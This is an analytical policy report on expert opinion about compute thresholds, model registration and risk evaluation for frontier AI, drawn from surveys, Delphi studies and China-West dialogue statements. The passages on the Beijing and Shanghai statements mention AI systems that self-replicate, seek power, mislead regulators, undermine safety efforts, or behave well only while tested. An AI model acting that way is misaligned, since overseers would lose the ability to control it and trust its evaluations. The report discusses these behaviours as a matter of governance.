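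That last statement also divided respondents more than any other in the survey, with a standard deviation of 0.97, though a statement about pausing development at a capability threshold was close behind at 0.96. The standard deviation would have been about twice as large if respondents had split into two opposed camps, so many of the answers must have been mild or neutral. If the respondents had been a random sample of experts, the margin of error on the mean score of 0.28 would be about 0.16 either way. Support for compute thresholds was therefore weak but probably real, at least among people like those who answered.

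The same people gave 0.28 to having compute thresholds and 0.97 to a duty that applies when a model exceeds one, likely because the later statements are conditional. Someone who would rather have no compute threshold can still think that, if there is one, crossing it should lead to a risk assessment. The 0.68 for scrutiny probably includes some such conditional support, so it overstates how many experts would choose to introduce a compute threshold.

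Experts supported notifying the government more strongly as the trigger came closer to actual danger. The average score was 0.65 when a model exceeds a compute threshold, 1.04 for a capability threshold and 1.26 for a red line. This fits the argument that a crude trigger justifies only light duties. But the experts preferred risk assessments to notification as a response to high compute, even though assessments cost developers far more. Perhaps they saw little use in a notice that contains no test results.

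Respondents also rejected a single compute threshold, the approach California, New York and South Korea have adopted. That result is hard to interpret, because people who want no compute threshold would also disagree with the statement. Having at least two tiers scored only 0.24. Respondents answered "I don't know" to these two statements more often than to any others in the survey (12.4% and 13.7%).

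Existing compute thresholds fall short on the qualities the experts wanted in any threshold. The experts gave the highest score in the survey, 1.56, to thresholds that outsiders can verify, whereas regulators still depend on developers' own compute figures. Regular updating scored 1.47, and the European threshold hasn't changed since negotiators agreed on it in 2023. International harmonisation scored 1.14, but the European figure is a tenth of the one used in California and South Korea.

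### Support for evaluation, and doubts about it

The experts supported capability and risk thresholds much more than compute thresholds, though they doubted that anyone could apply either reliably. They agreed that capability thresholds are hard to set and check because current model evaluations are limited (1.21), and that risk thresholds are too, because there are no reliable ways to estimate risk (1.23). They seem to have chosen thresholds by what a threshold should measure, and left the problem of how to measure it for later.

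The surveyed experts agreed that crossing a capability threshold should indicate a need for more safeguards (1.21, where 0 is neutral). They were less sure about using these thresholds to decide whether to release a model (0.79) or pause its development (0.50). If a model exceeds a risk threshold, they wanted the company to examine it further before release (1.49). They were neutral (0.00) on whether unreliable risk estimates are a reason to avoid a strict rule against releasing such a model.

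Among the experts, checking whether a system exceeds any threshold scored 1.46 before release, 0.83 during training and 0.46 before training. The low score before training seems to count against compute thresholds, because their main practical advantage is that a developer knows the amount of compute before training. But the statement covered every kind of threshold, and most can't be checked until a model exists, so a question about compute alone might have had a different result.

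The experts strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and rejected letting companies set them alone (−1.43). They also opposed leaving the task to governments alone, though less strongly (−0.42), and preferred panels that include companies, governments, researchers and the people affected (1.08). For checking whether a system exceeds a threshold, they rated accredited third parties highest (1.28), followed by state bodies (0.89) and the companies themselves (0.79).

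### Companies and everyone else

The widest gap that Schuett and colleagues report between private-sector participants and others is on using compute to identify systems that need scrutiny. Private-sector participants averaged −0.17 and the others 0.79. The private-sector average is nearly neutral, though Schuett and colleagues describe it as a tendency to disagree.

The averages also seem to come from very few people. In the paper's list of differences, all five private-sector averages are multiples of one twelfth and all five averages for other participants are multiples of one thirty-third, as they would be for groups of 12 and 33. About 25 people said they worked in the private sector, so the analysis may have left out anyone who skipped a statement. If it included only 12 of them, one person moving from "strongly disagree" to neutral would have raised the private-sector average to zero.

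The gap is more reliable than either average. Its 95% interval runs from 0.43 to 1.48 points, assuming the printed 0.148 is a misprint for 1.48. With 98 statements, about five gaps would have intervals that exclude zero by chance alone, so the smaller gaps are weaker evidence. Private-sector participants were also less supportive of separate thresholds for open-weight models (−0.42 against 0.52) and of notifying an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). They were less worried about the limits of model evaluations (0.67 against 1.45).

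Self-interest could explain much of this, since companies would have to do the extra testing and reporting. But the private-sector participants came from a much broader group than the companies that train frontier models. Those who agreed to be named include people from Google and Microsoft, but also from IBM, the accounting firm PwC and several small companies. Many of these companies would probably never exceed a compute threshold.

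### Reasons given in the public consultation

A survey of this kind records how strongly people agree but gives little information about why. The OECD also put six open questions on its website between July and October 2024, and 45 people answered. Two analysts sorted the answers by theme.

| What participants said about compute thresholds | Number |
|---|---|
| Compute is an imperfect proxy for risk | 25 |
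| Compute indicates capability before development and deployment | 19 |
| Thresholds can quickly become outdated | 14 |
| Compute is quantifiable | 12 |
| Thresholds are enforceable | 6 |
| Outsiders can verify compute | 3 |

Most of those who discussed compute thresholds (26 people) wanted them used only in combination with other kinds of threshold. Three thought compute was enough by itself, and four strongly opposed using it. One participant pointed out that a threshold set too low would cover too many models, while one set too high would be "decorative". Only three people mentioned outside verification as an advantage of compute, although the surveyed experts valued verifiability more than any other quality.

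When asked what should happen if a system exceeds a threshold, 15 participants suggested continuous monitoring and testing, and 13 wanted rules on accountability and liability. Five supported compulsory third-party evaluation through licensing or certification.

These counts show which arguments were common among people who already followed the debate. Anyone could take part, but the participants included Lennart Heim and Sara Hooker, who had written leading papers for and against compute thresholds, and other participants recommended both papers. The consultation therefore adds little independent support for either side, though it suggests that the compromise of using compute alongside other measures was popular well beyond the people who first proposed it.

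### How far the wording shaped the answers

None of the 98 statements addressed whether thresholds are a good way to govern AI. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may have implied that they are. Some participants questioned this in the comment boxes, and four objected that the fixed answers gave them too little room to reject the survey's assumptions and terms.

The statement that scored 1.20 included its own justification: since training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, it should not be used alone to determine whether a risk is unacceptable. Hardly anyone would disagree, including the strongest supporters of compute thresholds, so the high score is less informative than it appears. The statements about compute's role also closely follow the case for using it as a first filter, which Heim and Koessler developed at GovAI, and an opponent of thresholds would have written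 different ones.

People who fill in long questionnaires also tend to agree with the statements they are given. The experts agreed that risk thresholds should be based on those in other industries (0.61), and agreed slightly more that such thresholds might not suit AI (0.82). The two views are compatible, but agreement with both suggests that modest positive scores shouldn't be taken as firm endorsements. Comparing scores within the survey is safer than relying heavily on any single score.

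Every question was optional, and the number of answers fell from about 160 at the start to about 115 at the end. If critics of compute thresholds were more likely to stop answering, the later scores are too high. About 148 people answered the statement on having compute thresholds, and about 116 answered the later one on risk assessments. Even if all 32 who dropped out had somewhat disagreed with the later statement, its average would have fallen only from 0.97 to about 0.5, so dropouts probably don't account for the support.

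The survey's date is a bigger problem for using the results today. OpenAI released o1 in the same month that the survey opened, so few participants can have fully considered how reasoning models affect compute thresholds. They also answered before DeepSeek released V3, a near-frontier model trained with less compute than the European threshold. A survey now might well find less support for compute and more for evaluation, but the 2024 figures aren't evidence of that.

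### Registration in an earlier survey

The OECD survey had no statement about registries; its closest statements were about notification. The best available evidence of expert opinion on registration predates that survey.

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) surveyed specialists on what companies should do if they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. The survey was sent to 92 specialists in spring 2023, about six weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The 51 who replied rated 50 practices on a scale from −2 to 2.

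Evaluating models for dangerous capabilities and assessing risk before release scored highest, at 1.9 each. Registering large training runs in advance with a state authority scored 1.1, below the average of 1.39 for all 50 practices and the lowest of any practice concerning a model's development. Notifying a state authority before release scored 0.9.

Only 4.5% of all the respondents' ratings were negative. The paper suggests that abstract wording contributed to this, because a practice is easier to support when nobody has specified what it would involve. With so few negative ratings, a score of 1.1 indicates lukewarm support. But the statement deliberately left open which state authority would receive the registration, and some respondents may have supported the idea while doubting that a suitable authority existed. The statement also concerned registration before training, whereas McKernon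 and colleagues later proposed release as the deadline.

AI company staff supported the 50 practices more strongly overall than academics did, with average scores of 1.54 and 1.16. But they were less supportive of notifying the state before release, averaging 0.5 compared with 1.5 for academics. With 25 respondents from companies and 13 from universities, this second difference wasn't statistically significant. The private sector was also less favorable to notification in the OECD survey, and both results are consistent with companies accepting safety work more readily than official oversight of it.

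### Two Delphi studies

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and usually see a summary of one another's answers before the next. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) used a version designed to bring out disagreements about policy. Of the 203 specialists in European AI policy invited, 29 took part in at least one of two rounds in spring 2024, only three of them from industry.

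The study had no question on compute thresholds or registries. The closest statement was that the European Union should regulate the infrastructure, computing power and chips behind AI as well as its uses. It scored 3.53 on a scale from 1 to 5, equivalent to 0.53 on the OECD survey's scale. Eleven of the 19 people who answered agreed and four disagreed. This is weak evidence because the group was so small that one more supporter would have lifted agreement above the 60% that the study required for even a low level of consensus.

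In another question, 21 participants ranked five aims of AI policy. Regulating access to compute and data tied with guaranteeing the safety of advanced models through evaluations and restrictions. Both had an average rank of 3.0, which is what random ranking would produce, and the other three aims averaged close to that. Participants said they found the ranking questions difficult, and the result gives no reason to prefer either aim.

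The experts were much clearer about enforcement. Four in five opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation. When Ojanen and colleagues asked what would keep European AI rules up to date, experts gave the highest rating, 4.44 out of 5, to enough resources for the AI Office and national authorities. That judgement has held up well, since the Office still depends heavily on developers to report incidents and compute.

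Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts over three rounds between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the largest and most recent of these studies. The researchers, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked how severe 24 kinds of risk are, who is vulnerable to them and who should address them.

The experts put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI with dangerous capabilities at 21.5% over five years if governments and companies continued as before. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With "pragmatic mitigations", the figure fell to 12%. The researchers deliberately left the mitigations undefined. One expert may have imagined compulsory licensing and another a few voluntary tests, so the lower figure can't be attributed to any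 of the three instruments. Saeri and colleagues also warn that specialists in AI risk may give higher probabilities than experienced forecasters would.

For most risks, the experts assigned the greatest responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. This supports aiming rules at developers rather than users, and all three instruments can do that. It doesn't help a government decide whether to select those developers by compute, spending or test results.

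### Where the experts live

About two-thirds of the OECD survey's participants who gave a country lived in one of four: the United States (31.0%), Britain (16.4%), France (13.8%) or Canada (5.2%). The paper groups the remaining third as "others", some of whom lived in other rich countries. This group included about 39 people if the percentages refer to the 116 who finished the survey.

Developing countries had some representation. The named participants include officials from Colombia's planning department and Mexico's transparency institute, and the outside researchers' institutions include the Chinese Academy of Sciences. But the paper gives no separate results for developing countries, and others can't calculate them because Schuett and colleagues withheld demographic data to protect participants' anonymity.

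The MIT study drew experts from 37 countries, which sounds more representative than it was. Of its 272 participants, 211 gave a region, and 79% of those named North America or Europe:

| Region | Experts |
|---|---|
| North America | 91 |
| Europe | 76 |
| Asia | 17 |
| Oceania | 15 |
| Middle East | 6 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 |
| Africa | 2 |
| Other | 1 |

At most 28 of these experts, or 13%, came from developing countries, where most of the world's people live. That count assumes that everyone in the Asian and Middle Eastern groups came from a developing country. Only five experts came from Africa and Latin America, far too few to represent two continents. If their answers varied as much as those on compute thresholds in the OECD survey, the margin of error on their average would be nearly one point, the distance between "neutral" and "somewhat agree".

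The European study excluded other regions by design. No known survey compares experts from developed and developing countries on compute thresholds, registration or risk evaluation. The surveys therefore can't show whether the global North and South agree on these instruments.

Such a comparison would need about 60 experts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a point, if answers varied as much as they did on compute thresholds in the OECD survey. Experts from China would need to form a separate group, since China builds frontier models. The survey should also include direct questions about registries and offer "no threshold" as an answer.

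## What Chinese and Western experts agreed in unofficial dialogues

Besides answering surveys, experts from China and the West have met and signed joint statements. ITU listed the three instruments as best practices when describing such meetings. The statements show which of the instruments the experts endorsed.

### How the meetings work

Participants in unofficial dialogues may still have close contacts in government. American and Soviet scientists met unofficially at the Pugwash conferences during the Cold War. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) advises organisers of similar meetings on AI to find funders who favour neither side, choose a neutral place such as Singapore or Switzerland, and treat the discussion as joint research rather than negotiation. It also recommends not disclosing who said what.

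Guest and colleagues warn that participants in a badly run meeting might pass on methods for building more powerful models, or lose influence at home because critics accuse them of dealing with an adversary. Chinese participants will on average have closer ties to their government than Americans do, which may limit what they can say. Confidentiality helps people speak freely, but it means outsiders see only the final text and not the proposals that failed.

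Concordia AI counts 12 unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West, according to Kimmel, a former US diplomat writing for the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026. One of the best documented is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four computer scientists convened it: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. The Safe AI Forum, which runs the meetings, takes no money from AI companies, according to the overview page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

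### The statements from 2023 to 2026

The group first met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Its statement (IDAIS, 2023) recommended mandatory registration for creating, selling or using any model above a capability threshold, including copies and derivatives of open-source models. This goes further than the registry that McKernon and colleagues later designed, which would exempt members of the public who use an unregistered model. The signatories also wanted governments to monitor large data centres and require independent audits of frontier developers.

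One of the experts' requests at Ditchley amounts to licensing, though they didn't use the word. It would require developers of the most advanced models to convince regulators, during training and again before release, that their systems would not cross certain red lines. The statement doesn't give a compute threshold or explain how a developer would know before training that its model will be capable enough to need registration.

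Gillian Hadfield signed the Ditchley statement three months after she and two co-authors proposed a national registry. The statement's reason for registration, that it would give governments "critical and currently missing visibility" into new risks, is close to her own. The statement therefore shows that other experts accepted her idea, but not that they reached it independently.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the group's second meeting in Beijing that March, calls for immediate registration of models and training runs "above certain compute or capability thresholds". A compute threshold suits training runs better than a capability threshold because the developer knows the planned compute in advance. The signatories did not propose a specific compute threshold, although American and European policymakers had already chosen theirs.

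The Beijing statement sets five red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions to unduly increase its own power;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious losses;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

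Developers would have to show convincingly that their models won't cross these lines, through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof. This standard is very hard to meet by testing alone, because ruling out rare misbehaviour in even one kind of situation takes many test runs without a failure.

In Venice in September 2024, the experts discussed how states could enforce the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes emergency agreements between countries that cover model registration, incident reporting and contingency plans. An international body would ensure that each state adopted these measures. Registration had been a matter for national law in the two earlier statements.

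The Venice signatories proposed two levels of evaluation. Models below an "early-warning" level of capability would need only limited testing. Above that level, the developer would have to submit a safety case, and states could require independent experts to approve it before further training or release. The signatories defined a safety case as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. UK AISI defines it less strictly, as a structured argument. No developer could honestly supply most of the necessary numbers today. The signatories mentioned compute only indirectly, when discussing future methods for checking other countries' declarations of large training runs.

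The experts met in Shanghai in July 2025, mainly to discuss models that deceive people and escape control. The organisers' summary lists three demands: compulsory safety evaluations and monitoring, internationally verifiable red lines, and research into systems that are safe by design. The summary does not mention compute or registration. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), much of the statement the experts signed repeats earlier ones, but those described the dangers as largely in the future. The Shanghai signatories wrote that some systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' safety efforts. If they are right, evaluation is more urgent but its results are harder to trust, because a model may behave well only while someone is testing it.

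The latest statement comes from a meeting in London in April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text. The signatories expected that within a year, people with minimal resources would have access to some kinds of cyberattack that previously only states could carry out. They asked governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delayed release. They wanted a legal agreement, not only voluntary promises. For biology, they proposed tiers of oversight modelled on laboratory safety levels, with early access for the authorities so that developers don't make the important judgements alone.

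| Statement | Compute | Registration | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, October 2023 | No threshold; monitoring of large data centres | Models above a capability threshold | Independent audits and risk assessments |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Named as a threshold, alongside capability | Models and training runs | Developers must show that red lines will hold |
| Venice, September 2024 | No threshold; declarations of large training runs | Part of international emergency agreements | Safety cases above capability thresholds |
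| Shanghai, July 2025 (organisers' summary) | Not named | Not named | Compulsory evaluations and monitoring |
| London, April 2026 | Not named | Not named | Tests triggered by hacking ability |

The experts asked for some form of evaluation at every meeting, for registration at the first three, and for a compute threshold only in Beijing, as one of two options. Leaving the threshold out of later statements doesn't mean they rejected it. The Shanghai and London meetings had narrower subjects, and experts writing about hacking had little reason to repeat earlier advice on registration. The threshold also disappeared around the time reasoning models weakened the case for it, though the experts didn't give this as a reason in their statements.

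The London statement refers only to "frontier" systems and doesn't explain how to identify them, so an authority would still need a compute threshold or a quick test to select the models to examine.

### What Chinese and American documents have in common

A few dozen experts can agree on things that their governments would refuse. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) instead looked for common ground in documents written for domestic audiences. They collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, standards, company white papers and two draft Chinese AI laws by legal experts. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read them line by line and sorted 430 passages by the risks and forms of governance they mention. Two authors separately graded how far the countries overlapped on each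 topic, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed on a grade.

"Strong" means most of the material from the two countries agrees. "Moderate" means some agreement with important differences, and "weak" means most of the evidence points to different understandings.

| Overlap | Approaches to governance |
|---|---|
| Strong | Using AI to improve safety; bringing stakeholders together |
| Moderate | Licensing and registration; model evaluations; external audits; adversarial testing; watermarking |
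| Weak | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilots and testbeds |

There is no separate grade for compute thresholds. The closest category is probably controls on inputs, where the overlap is weak.

The countries may want different registries despite the moderate grade for licensing and registration. This category could include both China's filing procedure and a duty to inform the US government about a large training run, which have little in common except that both require paperwork.

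Both countries' documents call for testing before release, monitoring afterwards and standard methods, but the tests differ in what they measure. President Biden's order focused on whether a model makes it easier to build a biological weapon than the internet alone does. The closest Chinese equivalent that Siddiqui and colleagues found was a benchmark from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-linked think tank. It tested for hazardous chemicals under "content security", in the same group as gambling and pornography. As with China's filing tests, a model could pass by refusing to answer.

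The Chinese approach was already changing when the study ended. A 2024 draft of a Chinese safety standard mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft dropped the reference. Tencent's white paper cited the evaluations that American companies were running.

This difference in content may also explain why model evaluations received a higher grade than risk assessments. Two countries can both require tests without agreeing on which harms matter, but a risk assessment has to specify which harms it covers.

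The study has some weaknesses as evidence of agreement. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum and signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, and the paper was meant to find promising subjects for dialogue. Its authors didn't measure how consistently different researchers sorted the passages. People looking for common ground would be more likely to overstate the overlap than understate it, yet they graded the overlap on most forms of governance moderate or weak.

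The bigger problem is that the study predates the revocation of Executive Order 14110. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from nine executive-branch documents, and the order supplied especially many. A new comparison might find less overlap on registration, because developers no longer have a federal duty to report training runs and the study excluded state laws such as California's. It might find more overlap on evaluation, because the US government now seeks access to leading models before release and China's revised safety framework covers weapons and loss of control.

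### ITU's sentence and its sources

The only footnote to ITU's sentence about best practices cites the guide by Guest and colleagues. ITU dates the guide April 2025, but the guide itself is dated 31 October 2023, the same day as the Ditchley statement, so it can't be evidence of what later dialogues focused on.

The "best practices" in the guide's title are also mainly advice on running a meeting, such as hiring translators and keeping remarks confidential. A separate chapter suggests subjects for discussion and outlines a three-part plan: licensing of the largest training runs, safety evaluations before release, and tracking of computing clusters. These resemble ITU's three instruments, and ITU may have taken its list from this chapter. If so, it replaced licensing with the milder "registration" and tracking of clusters with "compute thresholds". Guest and colleagues say that organisers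 shouldn't assume these measures are desirable or feasible.

The public statements support the ITU's sentence better than its own source does. In them, experts from China and the West repeatedly endorsed risk evaluation and, until 2024, model registration. The statements give little support to the claim that the dialogues "focused" on compute thresholds, though other meetings may have discussed thresholds in private.

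ITU also says experts from institutions in the global North and South took part. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the first four statements, with affiliations for nearly all of them. Of the 107 signatures, 44 are from people based in China and three are from two people in Singapore. The United Nations classes Singapore as a developing country in its statistics, though it is one of the richest places in the world. None of the listed affiliations is in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or South Asia.

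Other dialogues have included people from a wider range of regions than IDAIS. Concordia AI co-hosted a workshop in Shanghai in July 2025 on early warning and crisis coordination, with participants from South America as well as China, Europe, North America and other parts of Asia. Concordia AI didn't publish who said what. Guest and colleagues also recommend inviting people from third countries, partly so that the meeting looks less like a contest between the United States and China. Inviting them doesn't ensure that anyone discusses what a country without frontier developers needs from a registry or a threshold.

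### What the signatures show

The organisers choose whom to invite, and only people who approve of a joint statement sign it. A list of 32 names doesn't include those who declined to come or to sign, so the statements can't show what most experts in either country think. Seven people, including the four conveners, Hadfield and the Safe AI Forum's director, signed all four of the statements from 2023 to 2025. Because of this overlap, the four statements are much weaker evidence than four separate groups reaching the same conclusion would be.

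The statements do not bind anyone, including the signatories' employers. The chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed in Beijing and a researcher from Anthropic signed in Venice, but this did not oblige either company to register its models. No signatory lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind or DeepSeek as an affiliation.

Some of the Chinese signatures are still informative. Two CAICT officials, one of them the director of its AI institute, signed in Shanghai. CAICT tests models, helps write standards and advises the government, so its staff would be unlikely to endorse verifiable red lines in public if the idea were politically unacceptable in China. The signatures show that people close to policy were free to support the idea, but not that the Chinese government supports it.

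Organisers and participants claim that the dialogues have influenced governments. The organisers say officials "expressed enthusiasm" for the Beijing statement. In the press release *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the conveners, says many governments, including China's, have used the results as a reference in writing policy, but he names no particular rule. ITU says the dialogues have informed official negotiations and cites Siddiqui and colleagues, but that study analysed domestic documents and left out international declarations, so it couldn't have detected such an effect.

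The dates are evidence against the dialogues having influenced compute thresholds. The US order came before the Ditchley statement, and both the order and the European agreement on 10^25 FLOP came before the experts named compute in Beijing. Chinese scientists signed the Ditchley statement, but China's filing rules still have no compute threshold.

The dialogues more plausibly had a broader influence on what governments worry about. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), China's AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, grew out of several years of rising interest among Chinese scientists and policy figures. Carnegie's account of this history includes their participation in international forums such as the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. In a July 2026 speech quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026),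 President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems and for measures to "forestall loss of control". The Venice signatories had called for similar measures two years earlier, though Chinese officials could have taken these ideas from many other sources.

### From experts to governments

Kimmel polled seven former US officials who had taken part in talks with China and six people who worked in unofficial dialogues or AI safety on what an official dialogue between the two countries could achieve. They rated 12 topics from 1 to 5 for importance and for how likely talks were to make progress.

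The former officials and the dialogue participants both thought cooperation valuable. But the officials gave only two topics a better than even chance: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix security flaws in open-source software. The dialogue participants were more optimistic on nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined the two ratings, weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state groups, and nuclear risk ranked highest. Limits on models' biological abilities could involve evaluations, but neither compute thresholds nor model registration was among the top topics.

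The groups were so small that one person changing a rating from 2 to 5 would move an average by almost half a point. Kimmel found most of the participants through professional contacts, and the officials were all American. The difference in optimism is still believable, because the former officials have seen agreements fail. In 2015 China and the United States promised not to support commercial hacking. The promise depended on each country's intent, and neither trusted the other to judge it. During the 2023 spy balloon crisis, the Chinese military didn't answer a call on the emergency line.

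A compute threshold avoids arguments about intent, since a training run either exceeds 10^26 FLOP or doesn't, but the figure is hard to check. Regulators already depend on what domestic developers tell them, and a foreign government would know even less. Kimmel thinks China may see proposals for declaring compute as a disguised attempt to contain it, and will hesitate to offer the openness that arms control requires.

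*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) gives a more hopeful Chinese view of evaluation. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University, sees room for agreement on test methods, what to expect of developers before release, and how to report incidents. Xiao argues that the main obstacles are political, since experts are already discussing many of the technical questions at IDAIS and elsewhere. Xiao's suggestions don't include compute thresholds or registries.

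The US and Chinese governments have moved slowly. They held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November they agreed that humans, not AI, should control the launch of nuclear weapons. More than two years passed without another official AI dialogue. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that President Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new one, and that AI was again on the agenda when Xi visited the White House in September. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) adds that the United States also announced a channel for AI incidents. Of these steps, the channel is closest to the incident reporting that the Venice signatories wanted, and it could work without agreement on which models to register.

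The idea of a body to hold countries to common rules has made less progress. In October 2026, two years after the Venice meeting, about 400 researchers were still calling for an international organisation to enforce safety standards, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement from the talks included this. A shared compute threshold would need a much more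 detailed written agreement, including a number, rules for counting compute and a way for each country to check the other's figures.

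## Positions of experts and governments in developing countries

Although most developing countries have no company near a compute threshold, people there use foreign models heavily. India accounts for 16% of visitors to ChatGPT and Brazil for 5.8%, the largest shares after the United States, according to Dias's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*. The report was written for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large AI companies. Governments in developing countries know little about the models their people use. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) concludes that most UN member states depend on systems they "cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context".

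Developing countries that regulate foreign developers, as the European Union does, could face economic retaliation. Dias points out that the EU's AI Act provoked threats of tariffs, and that most developing economies couldn't withstand such pressure, especially if they depend on foreign aid. India may be an exception, because a company would be reluctant to leave its second-largest market. But visitor numbers probably overstate the Indian government's leverage, since they don't measure how much Indian users pay.

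### Rules for whoever runs the machines

Three scholars at the ILINA Program, an AI safety research organisation in Nairobi, challenge the assumption that only the United States, China and Europe matter for preventing an AI catastrophe. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue that countries such as India, Brazil and Singapore could become places where companies train dangerous models, or where programmers modify downloadable models to make them more dangerous.

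Abungu and colleagues suggest that a government with its own supercomputers require detailed reports from anyone who trains a large model on them, and require a pause if the model shows both significant capabilities and signs of misalignment. Private operators would monitor and report large training runs and verify their customers' identities. For data centres that foreign AI companies rent, Abungu and colleagues propose heavy fines for failing to report, random inspections, and close cooperation with any American or international regulator.

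These rules rely on training compute, but they put the duty on whoever runs the computers. They could therefore work in a country without a frontier developer. They would also give regulators a source of information other than the developer, which European regulators still don't have.

Many developing countries could host a training run at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but very few could host one the size of today's largest, roughly 5 x 10^27 FLOP. Abungu and colleagues took 10 megawatts as the minimum for a data centre that could train the most capable models of 2023, and found credible reason to think that many sites in developing countries met it. Ten megawatts would power about 14,000 H100 chips, not counting the power used for cooling. At 40% of their peak speed, these chips would reach the European threshold in about 20 days, but would need almost 28 years for a run of 5 x 10^27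 FLOP. To finish that run in 100 days, a developer would need about a gigawatt, or somewhat less with newer chips. Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt in India over ten years, though not necessarily at one site.

So far the leading companies have mostly trained their models close to home, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 in Iowa. Abungu and colleagues argue that this could change because training, unlike answering users' questions, doesn't require a data centre near the customer, and developing countries offer cheap land and generous incentives. Data-protection laws might also force companies to train where the data are. Training had not moved to developing countries on a large scale by 2025. The United Nations panel reports that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters that year and China had 15%, leaving 10%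 for all other countries, including Japan and those in Europe.

Governments in developing countries badly want investment in data centres. This is one reason to expect data centres to be built there, but it is also a reason to doubt that these governments would carry out the proposal's unannounced inspections. If one country did, a company could build in a neighbouring one instead, so countries in a region would probably have to adopt the same rules together.

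Abungu and colleagues gave a further reason, which is now weaker. In 2023, developers relied heavily on people to compare a model's answers and mark the better one, and some of these people worked in developing countries. Programs and other models now do much of the scoring in reinforcement learning. Abungu and colleagues had allowed for this possibility but expected people to keep a major role.

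Developing countries can also influence international rules without hosting data centres. Abungu and colleagues compare AI with two earlier disputes. In climate negotiations, developing countries argued that moving away from fossil fuels would hold back their growth. In disputes over drug patents, they argued that public health mattered more than intellectual property. Both arguments affected international rules. If these countries come to regard highly capable AI as essential to their development, they could oppose limits on it in the same way.

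### Misuse and missed use

Some analysts think developing countries would be right to object. LaForge (2024), in *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*, argues that countries with advanced AI industries worry mainly about misuse, while developing countries worry more about "missed use", the loss of what AI could do for farming, health and education. LaForge works for New America, a US think tank, so this is an outsider's account of what developing countries want. He sees the British safety summit and proposals for an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency as attempts to contain AI, which he argues would protect large companies in rich countries and hold back newcomers elsewhere.

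The objection that compute rules would hold back developing countries is much stronger against some rules than others. Requiring a short notice of a model's compute would hold nobody back. But if training above 10^25 FLOP were banned after American and Chinese companies had already passed that level, and those companies could keep their existing models, a laboratory in São Paulo could never catch up by the same route.

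Falling prices also make a fixed threshold harder on newcomers. By the earlier estimate, the chips for a 10^25 FLOP training run now cost a little over $3 million, which a well-funded Indian or Brazilian laboratory could pay. Its model would be far behind the frontier but would face the duties written for the world's most advanced models. A moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest run, would exempt it. Developing countries that hope to build their own models therefore have good reason to prefer a moving threshold.

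LaForge also warns that licensing and invasive reporting might suit the EU or China but could endanger human rights in Kenya or Brazil, and could slow start-ups and the adoption of AI. In China's filing system, registration and censorship are closely connected. Where courts are weak, a registry limited to a few frontier models seems safer than one covering every chatbot, because it gives officials less power over what people can read.

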